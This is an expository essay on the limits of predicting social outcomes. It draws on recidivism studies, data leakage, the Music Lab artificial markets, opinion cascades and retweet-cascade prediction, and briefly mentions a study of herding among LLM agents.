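If no method can beat a two-variable rule at predicting rearrest, the rule may have reached the limit of achievable accuracy because rearrest is mostly a matter of chance. But, as in the job-loss example, every model may instead lack the same important variable. Bansak raises both possibilities for rearrest and does not choose between them. Telling them apart requires new information.

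*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies low-security facilities in the American Midwest where residents write each other short notes of praise or correction as part of their therapy. Background facts from before entry predicted a return to prison within three years hardly better than guessing, with an AUC just above 0.5. When the researchers used a language model to turn more than 200,000 of these notes into numbers, the AUC rose to between 0.70 and 0.72.

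If a contest had used only the background facts, the models would have tied with scores near zero, and it would have been wrong to attribute this to chance. The notes made up for weak background data, but they raised accuracy only to the usual level, so the result does not show that rearrest is highly predictable. For comparison, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.72 on Dressel and Farid's defendants from a model with only age and prior offences.

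A larger dataset does not necessarily contain more relevant information. In *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*, Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021) followed 521 students at a Danish technical university for two years. Their data covered class attendance, phone use during lectures, time on campus, and whom each student called, texted and met, along with personality questionnaires. They tried to predict whether each student's university grades fell in the bottom fifth, middle three-fifths or top fifth. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 33%.

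The behavioural data reached 43%. Administrative records from before university, chiefly school grades and facts about the parents, reached 58%, and adding two years of tracking made no difference. This is more striking because the tracking took place while the students were earning the grades being predicted, whereas the records were already years old. Most of the records' advantage came from earlier grades, and family background up to age 14 predicted little better than guessing.

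The study covers only a few hundred students at one university, and the tracking data might have improved predictions more in a larger sample. Still, it shows that a model with an enormous amount of information about people can predict less accurately than one old school report. When adding rich data of a very different kind doesn't change accuracy, that is slightly stronger evidence of a ceiling than a tie between methods alone. Seven of the winning NIJ teams added outside data, mostly from the census, and gained little. But this was a weak test because the contest, to protect privacy, had located each parolee only within an area of at least 100,000 residents.

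### Where complex models win

Complex methods do predict better than simple ones when there are many patterns to learn and enough data to learn them from. In the M5 competition of 2020, 5,507 teams forecast the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores over the following 28 days. The winner used boosted trees and had an error 22% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *M5 accuracy competition*, 2022). Exponential smoothing averages past sales and gives recent days more weight.

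This sales forecasting task had most of the advantages that recidivism prediction lacks. Tills record sales nearly without error, the forecasts covered only four weeks, and the same events recurred thousands of times. A model trained on many products could learn from one how a price cut or a public holiday affects another, while exponential smoothing treats each product separately.

Even so, only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark. The winner's error was about half the benchmark's for total sales across all stores, but only a few per cent lower for a single product in a single store. Whether one shop sells two or three jars of a sauce on a Tuesday depends largely on a handful of customers, and averaging removes most of that randomness, as it did for the survey scales.

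Complex models can also outperform simpler ones on some criminal justice tasks. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a project for a team that could contact 100 people a month. The researchers therefore judged each model only by how many of its 100 highest-risk people went to jail in the following year. Random forests, which average many decision trees, consistently beat the other methods. In the final test, 46% of people in the top 5% by predicted risk had a new jail booking, compared with 2% of the least risky. A score averaged over everyone can miss an advantage in identifying the highest-risk people, who may be the only ones an agency contacts.

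### Data leakage

Some of the most impressive reported advantages of complex models over simple ones are errors caused by data leakage. Leakage occurs when information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction gets into the training or test data. Flexible models benefit most because they can pick up weak signs of the outcome that a simple regression would miss.

The NIJ contest may contain an example of leakage. The best team's R² for men jumped to 0.18 in the second year, when the organisers added facts about each person's time under supervision, such as the share of days in work. These facts were averages over all three years. Someone arrested in the fourteenth month and held in jail cannot go to work afterwards, so a low share of days in work may partly result from the arrest it helps to predict. Almost all the teams that listed their main variables for that year named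 employment among the top five. White, Rief and colleagues acknowledge that leakage could have made some variables look more important than they are. Nobody has measured how much of the jump leakage explains, and being in work may well prevent crime too.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined in detail the research on predicting civil wars, because some political scientists had reported that machine learning was far better at it than logistic regression. Of the 12 papers they checked, four made that claim, and all four contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than the kind of regression political scientists had used for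 decades.

One of the errors concerned missing data. Statistics on poor and unstable countries have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates based on the rest of the table. If they do this before setting aside the holdout data, and the estimates draw on whether a war broke out, the estimates for war years will resemble one another. A random forest can learn this pattern and use it to "predict" wars in the holdout data. It will fail on next year's data, because estimates for that year can't draw on outcomes nobody knows yet.

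A similar mistake made a predictor of hit songs look almost perfect. In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (2023), Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak played 24 songs to 33 people and recorded their bodily responses. A linear model with two measures identified the hits with 69% accuracy. They then generated a much larger synthetic dataset from these recordings, and machine learning reached 97% accuracy on it. Kapoor and Narayanan attributed this figure to leakage. Synthetic cases derived from the same songs end up in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by matching test cases to songs it was trained on. The larger dataset also still covered only 24 songs, which is far too few to show that hits can be predicted.

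## What happens when the same social process is run many times?

Even data on every song of the past year would not show whether hits are predictable, because each song came out only once. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. They may have misjudged what readers wanted, or the book may have been lucky, and sales figures cannot show which. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine going back to the day of publication and letting history run again many times. If the book succeeds every time, its own qualities probably explain its success. If it succeeds in some histories and flops in others, nobody could have been sure on that day that it would succeed.

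Running the same social process many times tests for a limit on predictability more directly than comparing models does, because researchers can hold the starting conditions fixed and measure how much the outcomes vary. They can't rerun a real market such as the book trade, but they can build a small artificial one and start several copies of it at once.

### Eight copies of a music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They ran two experiments with 14,341 people in total, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers. To check that the bands were unknown, they showed a list of the bands to a student radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of them.

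In each experiment, the website randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and participants did not know that other worlds existed.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second showed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

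The researchers measured a song's success by its market share, m, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. They measured inequality between the S songs in a world with the Gini coefficient:

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over every i and j) ÷ 2S

G is 0 if all songs have the same share and close to 1 if a single song has all the downloads. The unpredictability of song i is the average gap between its market shares in two different worlds:

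uᵢ = average of |mᵢ in world j − mᵢ in world k| over all pairs of worlds

A song with shares of 2%, 4% and 9% in three worlds has gaps of 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, so its unpredictability, the average gap, is about 4.7 points. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average over all 48 songs. Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even if nobody influenced anybody else. To allow for this, the researchers randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the gaps between the halves.

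| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (list sorted by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor who saw counts played the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p was about 0.06). There is therefore strong evidence that influence makes success less predictable, and somewhat weaker evidence that more influence makes it even less predictable.

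### How well appeal predicted success

Members of the independent group could not copy anyone, so their choices provide a measure of each song's appeal. In the eight worlds, the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the most appealing songs varied most, so failure was easier to predict than success.

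Salganik and Watts calculated how much it would help to know every song's appeal in advance. If a forecaster predicts an equal share for all 48 songs in the second experiment, the errors add up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. Predicting that each song will get the same share as in the independent group reduces the total by only 16%, to 0.65.

Some of the other 84% of the error probably came from a predictable effect of visible download counts rather than from luck. Suppose that two songs have shares of 60% and 40% in the independent group, and that visible counts always change these shares to 80% and 20%. This outcome is fully predictable, but a forecaster who uses the independent shares makes a total error of 0.4, against 0.6 for predicting equal shares, and so removes only a third of the error. Visible counts did widen the gaps between songs in Music Lab, so a forecaster who knew by how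 much would probably have removed more than 16% of the error.

The figure also depends on how people search. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international, using two worlds and an independent group. Knowing a song's appeal now reduced the prediction error by 38%. These participants each played about twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

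A song's success in one market barely helped predict its success in the other. Using its share among the older visitors to predict its share among the younger ones reduced the error by 2%, while predicting in the other direction increased it by 3%. This is partly because the two groups had rather different tastes, with a correlation of only 0.37 between their independent choices.

### How identical starts settle at different shares

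The Pólya urn, used earlier to model careers, can also model a market with two equally good songs. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, each representing a song. Each draw represents a download and adds another ball of the same colour, so a song's chance of being downloaded next always equals its current share of the balls in the urn.

The probability that red wins the first three downloads is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The other results (two, one or no downloads for red) also have a probability of 1/4 each. If visitors ignored the counts and tossed a coin, the probability that red wins all three would be 1/8. The shares become harder to move as downloads accumulate. Once the urn holds 100 balls, one more download changes a song's share by less than a percentage point. Red may settle near 20% in one copy of the market and near 70% in another, even though both copies started identically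 and the songs are equally good.

Early accidents in the urn affect all later choices, so chance doesn't average out over many cases the way it often does elsewhere, including in survey scales and sales across a whole chain of stores. If a market works like the urn, then on the first day its outcome is as hard to predict with a million customers as with a thousand.

Differences in appeal make the outcome more predictable if they are large compared with the effect of each download. Suppose the urn starts with two red balls and one blue. Red's final share is two-thirds on average, but blue still ends up ahead in 25% of runs. If the urn starts with 20 red balls and 10 blue, the ratio is the same, but each download changes the odds much less, so blue ends up ahead in only about 3% of runs.

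### Do better options recover?

People may follow the crowd less closely than they do in the urn model. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, points out that a worse option can keep its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its current share. In his example, only 15% of people prefer option A, but by chance 95% of the first choosers pick it. If the next people to choose compromise halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. This lowers A's share, so the people after them have less reason to choose it.

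This process can be slow, however. Suppose that

chance of choosing A = w × A's current share + (1 − w) × the share who prefer A

If w is below 1, A's share eventually returns to the share of people who prefer it, whatever happened at the start. On average, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the number of choices so far. With w at 0.5, the total number of choices must quadruple to halve the gap. It must grow 32-fold with w at 0.8, and about 1,000-fold with w at 0.9. People may therefore lose interest in the songs before the market corrects itself.

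To test whether Music Lab's song rankings moved closer to the songs' appeal over time, van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated the ranking in each half with the ranking by appeal. The table gives averages over the eight worlds and a benchmark from samples of the same size in the independent group.

| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, worlds with counts | 0.63 | 0.78 |
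| Experiment 1, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, worlds with counts | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The correlation between a song's ranking and its appeal rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. By the end of the first experiment, the ranking reflected appeal about as well as it did without social influence, though in the second experiment it had not yet reached that level. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors could not try all 48 songs and missed many of the best, while later visitors used the download counts to find them.

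These results are compatible with the original ones, because van de Rijt studied rankings and the original measure concerns market shares. A song with 10% of downloads in one world and 30% in another could be the most popular in both. Its rank would then be perfectly predictable, but the threefold difference in its market share would matter a great deal to a record company.

In 2008 Salganik and Watts ran a harsher test, which van de Rijt also reanalysed. In two worlds they let true download counts build up and then reversed them, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count, and the least popular at the top with the highest. The false counts increased downloads of weaker songs. But in all 20 pairs where the swap had favoured the weaker song, its advantage then shrank. Among the second half of visitors in one world, the song moved from first place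 to last got 75 downloads and the song that replaced it got 74. In the other world, the figures were 99 and 58.

That experiment ended before the correction was complete, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. It included seven choices between two options, such as two works of modern art or two film stars as candidates for president. When people saw no counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Van de Rijt then displayed counts that falsely gave this option about 93% of the choices, but it eventually lost its lead in all seven cases.

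The result was different when popularity also determined what people could see. Participants in this version could choose only between options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked, so many never saw the less popular one. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Media coverage of whatever is already popular and limited shelf space in shops may have a similar effect. If so, success in real markets depends more on early luck than it would if people simply imitated each other.

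### Political parties that swap sides

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) used the same design to study politics. A total of 4,581 Democrats and Republicans took part in two experiments, each with ten worlds. Participants said whether they agreed with statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, they could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

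In the first experiment, the parties did not differ significantly on any of the 20 issues when participants lacked this information. When participants had it, the average gap between the parties more than doubled, but its direction varied. On 13 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, for example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the reverse was true. The chance that the parties had swapped sides on a given issue between two randomly chosen worlds was 49%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

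The parties' views in the independent worlds had a correlation of only 0.18 (R² of about 0.03) with the final result in the worlds with influence. The views of the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 (R² of about 0.45) with the views of everyone after them. A forecaster could therefore have predicted much more after seeing the first ten answers than before the experiment began.

The second experiment used the same issues, but before giving their opinions, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree. Macy and colleagues had expected these tasks to strengthen social influence, but the tasks weakened it. The correlation with the independent views rose to 0.69, and the correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42. The R² of the independent views therefore rose from about 0.03 to 0.48, which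 shows that the same political question can be much more predictable in one setting than in another.

Macy and colleagues, unlike van de Rijt, found no sign that their worlds were converging, perhaps because they showed participants only which party was ahead. That signal stays equally strong until the lead changes. Music Lab displayed exact counts, so each person who ignored the crowd slightly weakened the signal for the next. Macy and colleagues argue that showing only the leader is realistic, because people often know which party supports a policy but seldom know by how much.

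*The marginal majority effect* (2024) helps reconcile the two sets of results. It provides evidence that even a narrow majority can sway people's choices, and finds that an early lead can become permanent when this effect exceeds the difference in quality between the options. When the effect is smaller, the better option recovers. Suppose that being ahead adds 10 percentage points to an option's support. If 45% of people prefer it on its merits, 55% will choose it once it is ahead, so it stays ahead. If only 35% prefer it, 45% will choose it and it will lose its lead. Macy and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which the parties hardly differed, where early luck should matter most.

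### Changing what people see

If unpredictability depends on how items are displayed, whoever controls the display can reduce it. In *Taming the unpredictability of cultural markets with social influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) created a market of science stories and varied how the website ranked them and whether readers saw other people's ratings. They concluded that unpredictability is not an inherent property of social influence.

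*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) offers a theoretical explanation, using a model in which customers try a product before deciding whether to buy it. In the model, the market converges on the best product if the website ranks products by quality. The top position attracts attention whichever product occupies it, so ranking songs by downloads amplifies early luck. If the best song is at the top, the same feedback favours it instead. A real website would first have to estimate quality, perhaps from the share of listeners who download a song after trying it.

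Salganik, Dodds and Watts concluded that social influence inherently limits prediction, whatever a forecaster's skill or information. That is reasonable for an outsider who can't change the website's rules. The website's owner can change them to make the result easier to predict, but that takes influence over the outcome, which is different from being able to foresee it.

### Reruns with AI agents

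Such experiments need thousands of people, so few researchers have repeated them at full size. Language models make reruns much cheaper. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) recreates Music Lab by having AI agents with invented personas recommend newly generated songs to one another. For each model, it compares one independent world with 16 worlds that have social influence, twice as many as in either original experiment.

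The paper concludes that groups of AI agents are prone to herding. This matters if such agents come to make many choices for people, but it is weak evidence about human crowds. Agents that run on the same model may share habits of judgement that a random group of teenagers does not, and these habits could make them imitate one another more or less than people do.

Simulation results also depend on the rules that researchers choose. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) ran a small market of AI agents repeatedly with the same values, costs and number of agents. It changed only the rules of exchange, such as whether sellers posted prices or agents bargained in pairs. Changing the rules altered the results about as much as a large difference between model families did. The spread of results under one set of rules may therefore be a poor guide to the same agents' results under another.

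### From small worlds to large ones

Music Lab shows that the same songs can have very different success when they start from zero downloads with similar audiences, but it doesn't measure how large this effect is outside the experiment. The website had no radio, reviews or advertising, and visitors could take part only once and could not share their opinions on it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts expect influence to be far stronger in real markets, which would make those markets less predictable than Music Lab.

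Other differences could make real markets more predictable. Each Music Lab world recorded only about 800 to 1,000 downloads, or roughly 20 per song, and the median visitor played one song and downloaded none. A few enthusiasts could therefore have a large effect. In one world, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song, which sharply reduced inequality for a while. Such accidents would matter less in a market with millions of customers if people mostly followed their own tastes, but not if the market behaved like the urn. A forecaster in a real market might also know which songs had large advertising budgets.

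The eight worlds also differed in who visited them and in what order. Salganik, Dodds and Watts write that knowing more about the songs or participants could not remove the unpredictability. This is true of knowledge about the audience as a whole, because the audience was the same in every world apart from chance differences. Someone who knew each visitor's tastes and the order of their arrival could presumably have made better predictions. Nobody has such information about a real market in advance, but people can observe its early results. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) used the Music Lab data to derive a rule for identifying the eventual winner early. The rule was not perfect, but it had considerable success, including on similar data that they had not used to develop it.

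### Replaying a strategy game

A computer game can be rerun far more exactly than a website experiment with human participants. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, is using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and observe the range of outcomes. They can also change one thing in the saved game and measure the effect.

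The second of these abilities helps with a common problem in forecasting. Suppose a forecaster expects the American economy to do badly if the Democrats win the next election. The forecaster may think that Democratic policies would harm the economy, or that voters will turn to the Democrats only if it is already weak. In the real world, there is only one election result and one economy to judge the forecast by. In *Freeciv*, the researchers can change a single decision, leave everything else as it was, and check whether a forecaster correctly predicted the difference.

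Researchers can also use replays to separate a forecaster's mistakes from chance. Suppose a player wins 700 of 1,000 games from the same position, and a forecaster had given that player a 60% chance. If the true chance is 70%, even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The forecaster's expected score is 0.22, so only 0.01 of it is learning error. If the game could be played only once, the forecaster would score either 0.16 or 0.36, and we couldn't tell from either score how good the forecast had been.

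Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast than *Freeciv*, but suggests that AI systems may lose about as much accuracy in the game as in reality when they move from ordinary questions to questions about causes. This is plausible but unproven, since a game has fixed rules and a limited set of moves, while people in politics can change the rules or do something nobody had anticipated.

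## Can anyone tell in advance what will spread online?

Nobody can rerun a social network from the same starting point, but the networks record how hundreds of millions of posts spread. When someone posts a link or a photo, some of the people who see it share it with their own followers, and some of those followers share it again. An information cascade is the original post plus all the reshares that follow from it. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) argue that cascades are a good test of whether anyone can predict complex social systems accurately, because researchers have unusually large amounts of data on them.

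Nearly all cascades are tiny, which makes predictions hard to evaluate. In one Twitter (now X) dataset, fewer than 3% of tweets reached ten retweets, while a very few reached many thousands. A program that predicts "fewer than ten" for every tweet is therefore right more than 97% of the time, but it never identifies a popular one. If a model instead predicts the exact number of retweets, a handful of giant cascades dominate its score. Predicting 1,000 retweets for a tweet that gets 10,000 produces a squared error of 81 million, the same as being wrong by nine on each of a million other tweets. Researchers can also test models on equal numbers of popular and unpopular posts, but posts do not arrive in those proportions. How predictable cascades seem depends heavily on which of these tasks a study uses.

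### Predicting retweets before the tweet goes out

Martin and colleagues took on a hard version of the task, predicting how many retweets a tweet would get using only information available before it was posted. After removing spam, they had 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last, so the models had to predict later events, unlike those in the Fragile Families Challenge.

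The models used each tweet's subject, the website it linked to, and how often people had retweeted earlier tweets with the same link. They also used the poster's number of followers, which of 100 topics the poster usually tweeted about, and whether the new tweet fitted that topic. The most important variable was the poster's past success, measured as the average number of retweets on their last 200 tweets.

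| Information used | Best R² |
|---|---|
| The tweet's content and the link's past success | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the poster, such as number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| Facts about the poster, including past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with no missing information | 0.48 |

Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the variables together, and information about the content added almost nothing to a model that already included it. A 2011 study of Twitter had reached an R² of about 0.34. Much more data and better methods improved on that score, but more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

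Martin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that much of the remaining error is due to chance. As with rearrest, though, a simple model and a complex one may perform equally well only because both lack the same information. The data described content crudely, recording whether a tweet linked to a news site and was about politics, but not whether its joke was funny. Past success also partly measures content, since someone who writes good jokes will usually have a good record. The results therefore show that a few content labels add little to what the poster's record already contains, not that content doesn't matter.

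### An artificial Twitter

To find out how well a perfectly informed forecaster could do, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades in a world where they controlled everything:

1. They built a network of 7 million users in which, as on Twitter, most had few connections and a few had enormous numbers.
2. They gave each post a reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of new people each sharer passes it on to. This stood for the post's quality.
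3. They chose a user to start the cascade, so that users with small and large followings posted about as often as they do on Twitter.
4. The post spread in rounds. Everyone who had just shared it had the same fixed chance of passing it to each of their connections, and the cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.
5. They ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 users and 800 values of R₀, or 8 billion in total.

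Cascades with the same user and the same R₀ still varied in size, and only chance could explain that variation. Comparing it with the variation among all cascades gives the best R² any forecaster could reach in this world.

When every post had the same quality, the ceiling on accuracy was about 0.93 at realistic values of R₀. All of that accuracy came from knowing who had posted, since the posts did not differ. Small differences in quality lowered the ceiling sharply. It fell to 0.60 when R₀ averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% from post to post, even though the forecaster still knew the exact quality of every post.

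A simpler model without a network helps explain why adding something the forecaster knows can make prediction harder. In it, each sharer brings in a random number of new sharers, which follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent events) with an average of R. If R is below 1, the average cascade has 1 ÷ (1 − R) members, including the original poster, and the variance of its size is R ÷ (1 − R)³.

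| R | Average size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |

As posts become more contagious, chance variation in cascade size grows faster than the average size. If half of all posts have an R of 0.5 and half have an R of 0.9, predicting size from each post's R gives an R² of only about 0.03. The more contagious posts spread further on average, but most of the variation is among those posts. The table also shows that small mistakes about quality can cause large errors in predicted size. A forecaster who thinks a post's R is 0.8 when it is 0.9 expects a cascade half the true average size.

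Martin and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by giving the forecaster only a noisy estimate of R₀. When the true value was 0.3, increasing the typical error of the estimate from 20% to 30% of that value reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. But every post in that test had the same quality, so a forecaster who knew that could have ignored the estimates and kept the higher score. The drop therefore comes from trusting bad estimates, which is closer to learning error than to a lower ceiling. If posts differ in quality, however, a forecaster needs the estimates, and errors in them do lower the ceiling.

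The paper concludes that realistic limits are probably close to the 0.48 its models reached on real tweets. Its simulation supports this only loosely, because the simulated ceiling can be 0.93, 0.60 or lower, depending on how much posts differ in quality and how well anyone can judge that quality. Nobody has measured either on Twitter. The simulation also left out tight-knit groups of friends and limits on users' attention. It does show convincingly that knowing both the poster and the post's quality may not be enough for accurate prediction.

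### Watching the first few shares

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by asking a different question, which was whether a Facebook photo with five reshares would reach ten. They made this prediction after observing the first five reshares of each of 150,572 photos that people and organisations had posted publicly.

Doubling is a convenient target for prediction because about half of the cascades that reach k reshares go on to double, whatever k is, so guessing is right about half the time at every stage. This follows from the distribution of cascade sizes, in which the fraction of cascades with k reshares that go on to reach a larger number s is roughly k ÷ s.

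| Information used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Speed of the first reshares | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared | 73.0% |
| Shape of the early cascade and the network around it | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

Predictions improved as cascades grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten. Predictions were also more accurate for photos from organisations' and celebrities' pages (over 80% correct) than for photos from ordinary users (just under 70%).

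Predicting with 80% accuracy whether a photo's reshares will double still leaves a lot of uncertainty about which photos will be hits. By the k ÷ s rule, about one in 200 photos with five reshares will reach 1,000. Knowing for certain that a photo would pass ten would raise that estimate only to about one in 100. The task also excludes every photo that never reached five reshares.

Cheng and colleagues then looked at copies of the same photo that different people had uploaded. In a typical group of copies, one or a few got most of the reshares, much as the same song could succeed in one Music Lab world and fail in another. The researchers took ten copies from each of 983 groups and used their early spread to predict which would do best. They picked the right copy 50% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Luck doesn't explain all of the difference in the copies' success, because the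 people who posted them had different audiences.

Predicting from early growth, which researchers call "peeking", is useful to a marketer who can still change a campaign or a moderator deciding which rumour to check. But it relies largely on cumulative advantage, the tendency of early success to bring more success. A film's opening weekend predicts its total earnings well, but a studio can't use it to choose which film to make. A forecast made before release would have to identify something about the film, its makers or its market that leads to success.

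Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, measured how much of peeking's accuracy comes from the speed of early adoption. They used data on the first five people to adopt a song on Last.fm, a link on Twitter, a photo on Flickr or a book on Goodreads to predict whether the item would end up in the more popular half. Their models were correct up to 83% of the time on Twitter. On all four sites, the average speed of those first adoptions predicted popularity better than all their data on the adopters and their social networks. When they compared only items that had become equally popular in the same amount of time, accuracy fell below 65% on every site. The models relied mostly on the tendency of fast-starting items to end up more popular, and explained little about why some items start fast.

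### How the choice of task changes the answer

Studies of online popularity have reported both very high and very low accuracy, often for tasks that sound alike. In slides for a talk on their work, Martin and colleagues list several:

| What the study predicted | Information used | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone will retweet a tweet | Topics | F1 of 0.47 |
| Whether a tweet will pass a chosen number of retweets | Content | F1 above 0.9 |
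| Which of two posts will do better | Wording | 65.6% correct |
| Whether a cascade will double | Early growth | AUC of 0.88 |

The second study described its predictions as highly accurate, but a naive rule also does extremely well on that task.

In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) showed that such differences can arise even when the data and the model stay the same. They went back to the tweets from February 2015 and used a single model based on the poster's average past success. They then varied the measure of accuracy, the number of retweets that counted as success, and the cut-off for leaving out unpopular tweets. Using defensible choices, one researcher could have reported AUC for a subset of the tweets and called the predictions extremely accurate, while another who reported R² for all of them would have concluded that 60% of the variance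 was unexplained. Hofman and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on shared tasks, report several measures, and publicly commit to their choices before testing a final model.

How predictable virality appears still depends on how "viral" is defined. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) uses the first ten tweets about a news story to predict whether it will go viral. For true stories, narrowing the definition of "viral" from the top half to the top 5% raises AUC from 0.73 to 0.91. For false stories, the same change lowers AUC from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

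### What friends' posts reveal

Researchers can also use information theory to find a limit on prediction without building a predictor. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) used this approach in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* to study what people write, rather than how far it spreads. They collected about 31 million tweets from 927 people and the 15 accounts each person mentioned most, and asked how well anyone could predict a person's next word.

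They first estimated entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word in bits. The estimate depends on how often a person repeats sequences of words that have appeared before, since long repeats mean predictable text. The average was about 6.6 bits, which is as uncertain as choosing among roughly 100 equally likely words. A formula called Fano's inequality then converts entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. If h is the entropy and z is the number of words in the person's vocabulary, the ceiling Π is the solution to

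h = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (z − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right, and the last is the uncertainty about which other word is correct if the guess is wrong. With a typical vocabulary of 5,000 words, the average ceiling on accuracy was about 53% for a forecaster who had only the person's own past tweets.

Tweets from ten of a person's contacts gave a higher ceiling on predictive accuracy than the person's own past tweets. Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated beyond 15 contacts and estimated a ceiling of 61% from contacts alone and 64% with the person's own tweets added. They conclude that a platform could in principle keep about 95% of its predictive accuracy for someone who deletes their account.

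That 95% is less alarming given that much of what makes a person's words predictable is ordinary English and the news of the day. When random strangers replaced the person's contacts, the ceiling was still 51%, or 80% of the maximum. Real friends raised the ceiling by about ten percentage points.

The ceilings also assume that people's writing habits do not change over time and that they have tweeted enough for a reliable estimate. Fano's inequality gives the highest accuracy compatible with a given entropy, but forecasters may not be able to reach it in practice. The figures of 61% and 64% depend on a curve fitted to at most 15 contacts. The ceilings apply only to forecasters who learn from those tweets, so a language model also trained on much of the internet could exceed them. Being able to predict every word of a tweet would not be enough to predict how many people will share it.

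### Newer models and larger datasets

Language models can describe a post in far more detail than the topic labels of 2016, so content might now predict more. De Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia (2026), in *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram*, tested this with samples from 15.7 million sponsored posts. They used a language model to turn each caption into numbers that represent its meaning, and gave these to boosted decision trees along with facts such as posting time and account type. They left out the account's follower count and how its earlier posts had done. R² was 0.40 for likes and 0.49 for comments, or 0.32 and 0.43 with the captions alone.

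These scores are much higher than the 0.05 that content gave in 2016, but the task was easier in two ways. The researchers predicted the logarithm of the number of likes, which makes giant posts matter much less. On that scale, predicting 1,000 likes for a post that gets 10,000 is about as bad as predicting 10 for a post that gets 100. They also divided the posts at random, so the same account could appear in both the training and the test data. A slogan or favourite hashtag can reveal who wrote a caption, and the model may then have predicted that account's usual number of likes. The researchers acknowledge that their scores are an upper limit for accounts the model has never seen. For people with more than a million followers, R² for likes was only 0.21.

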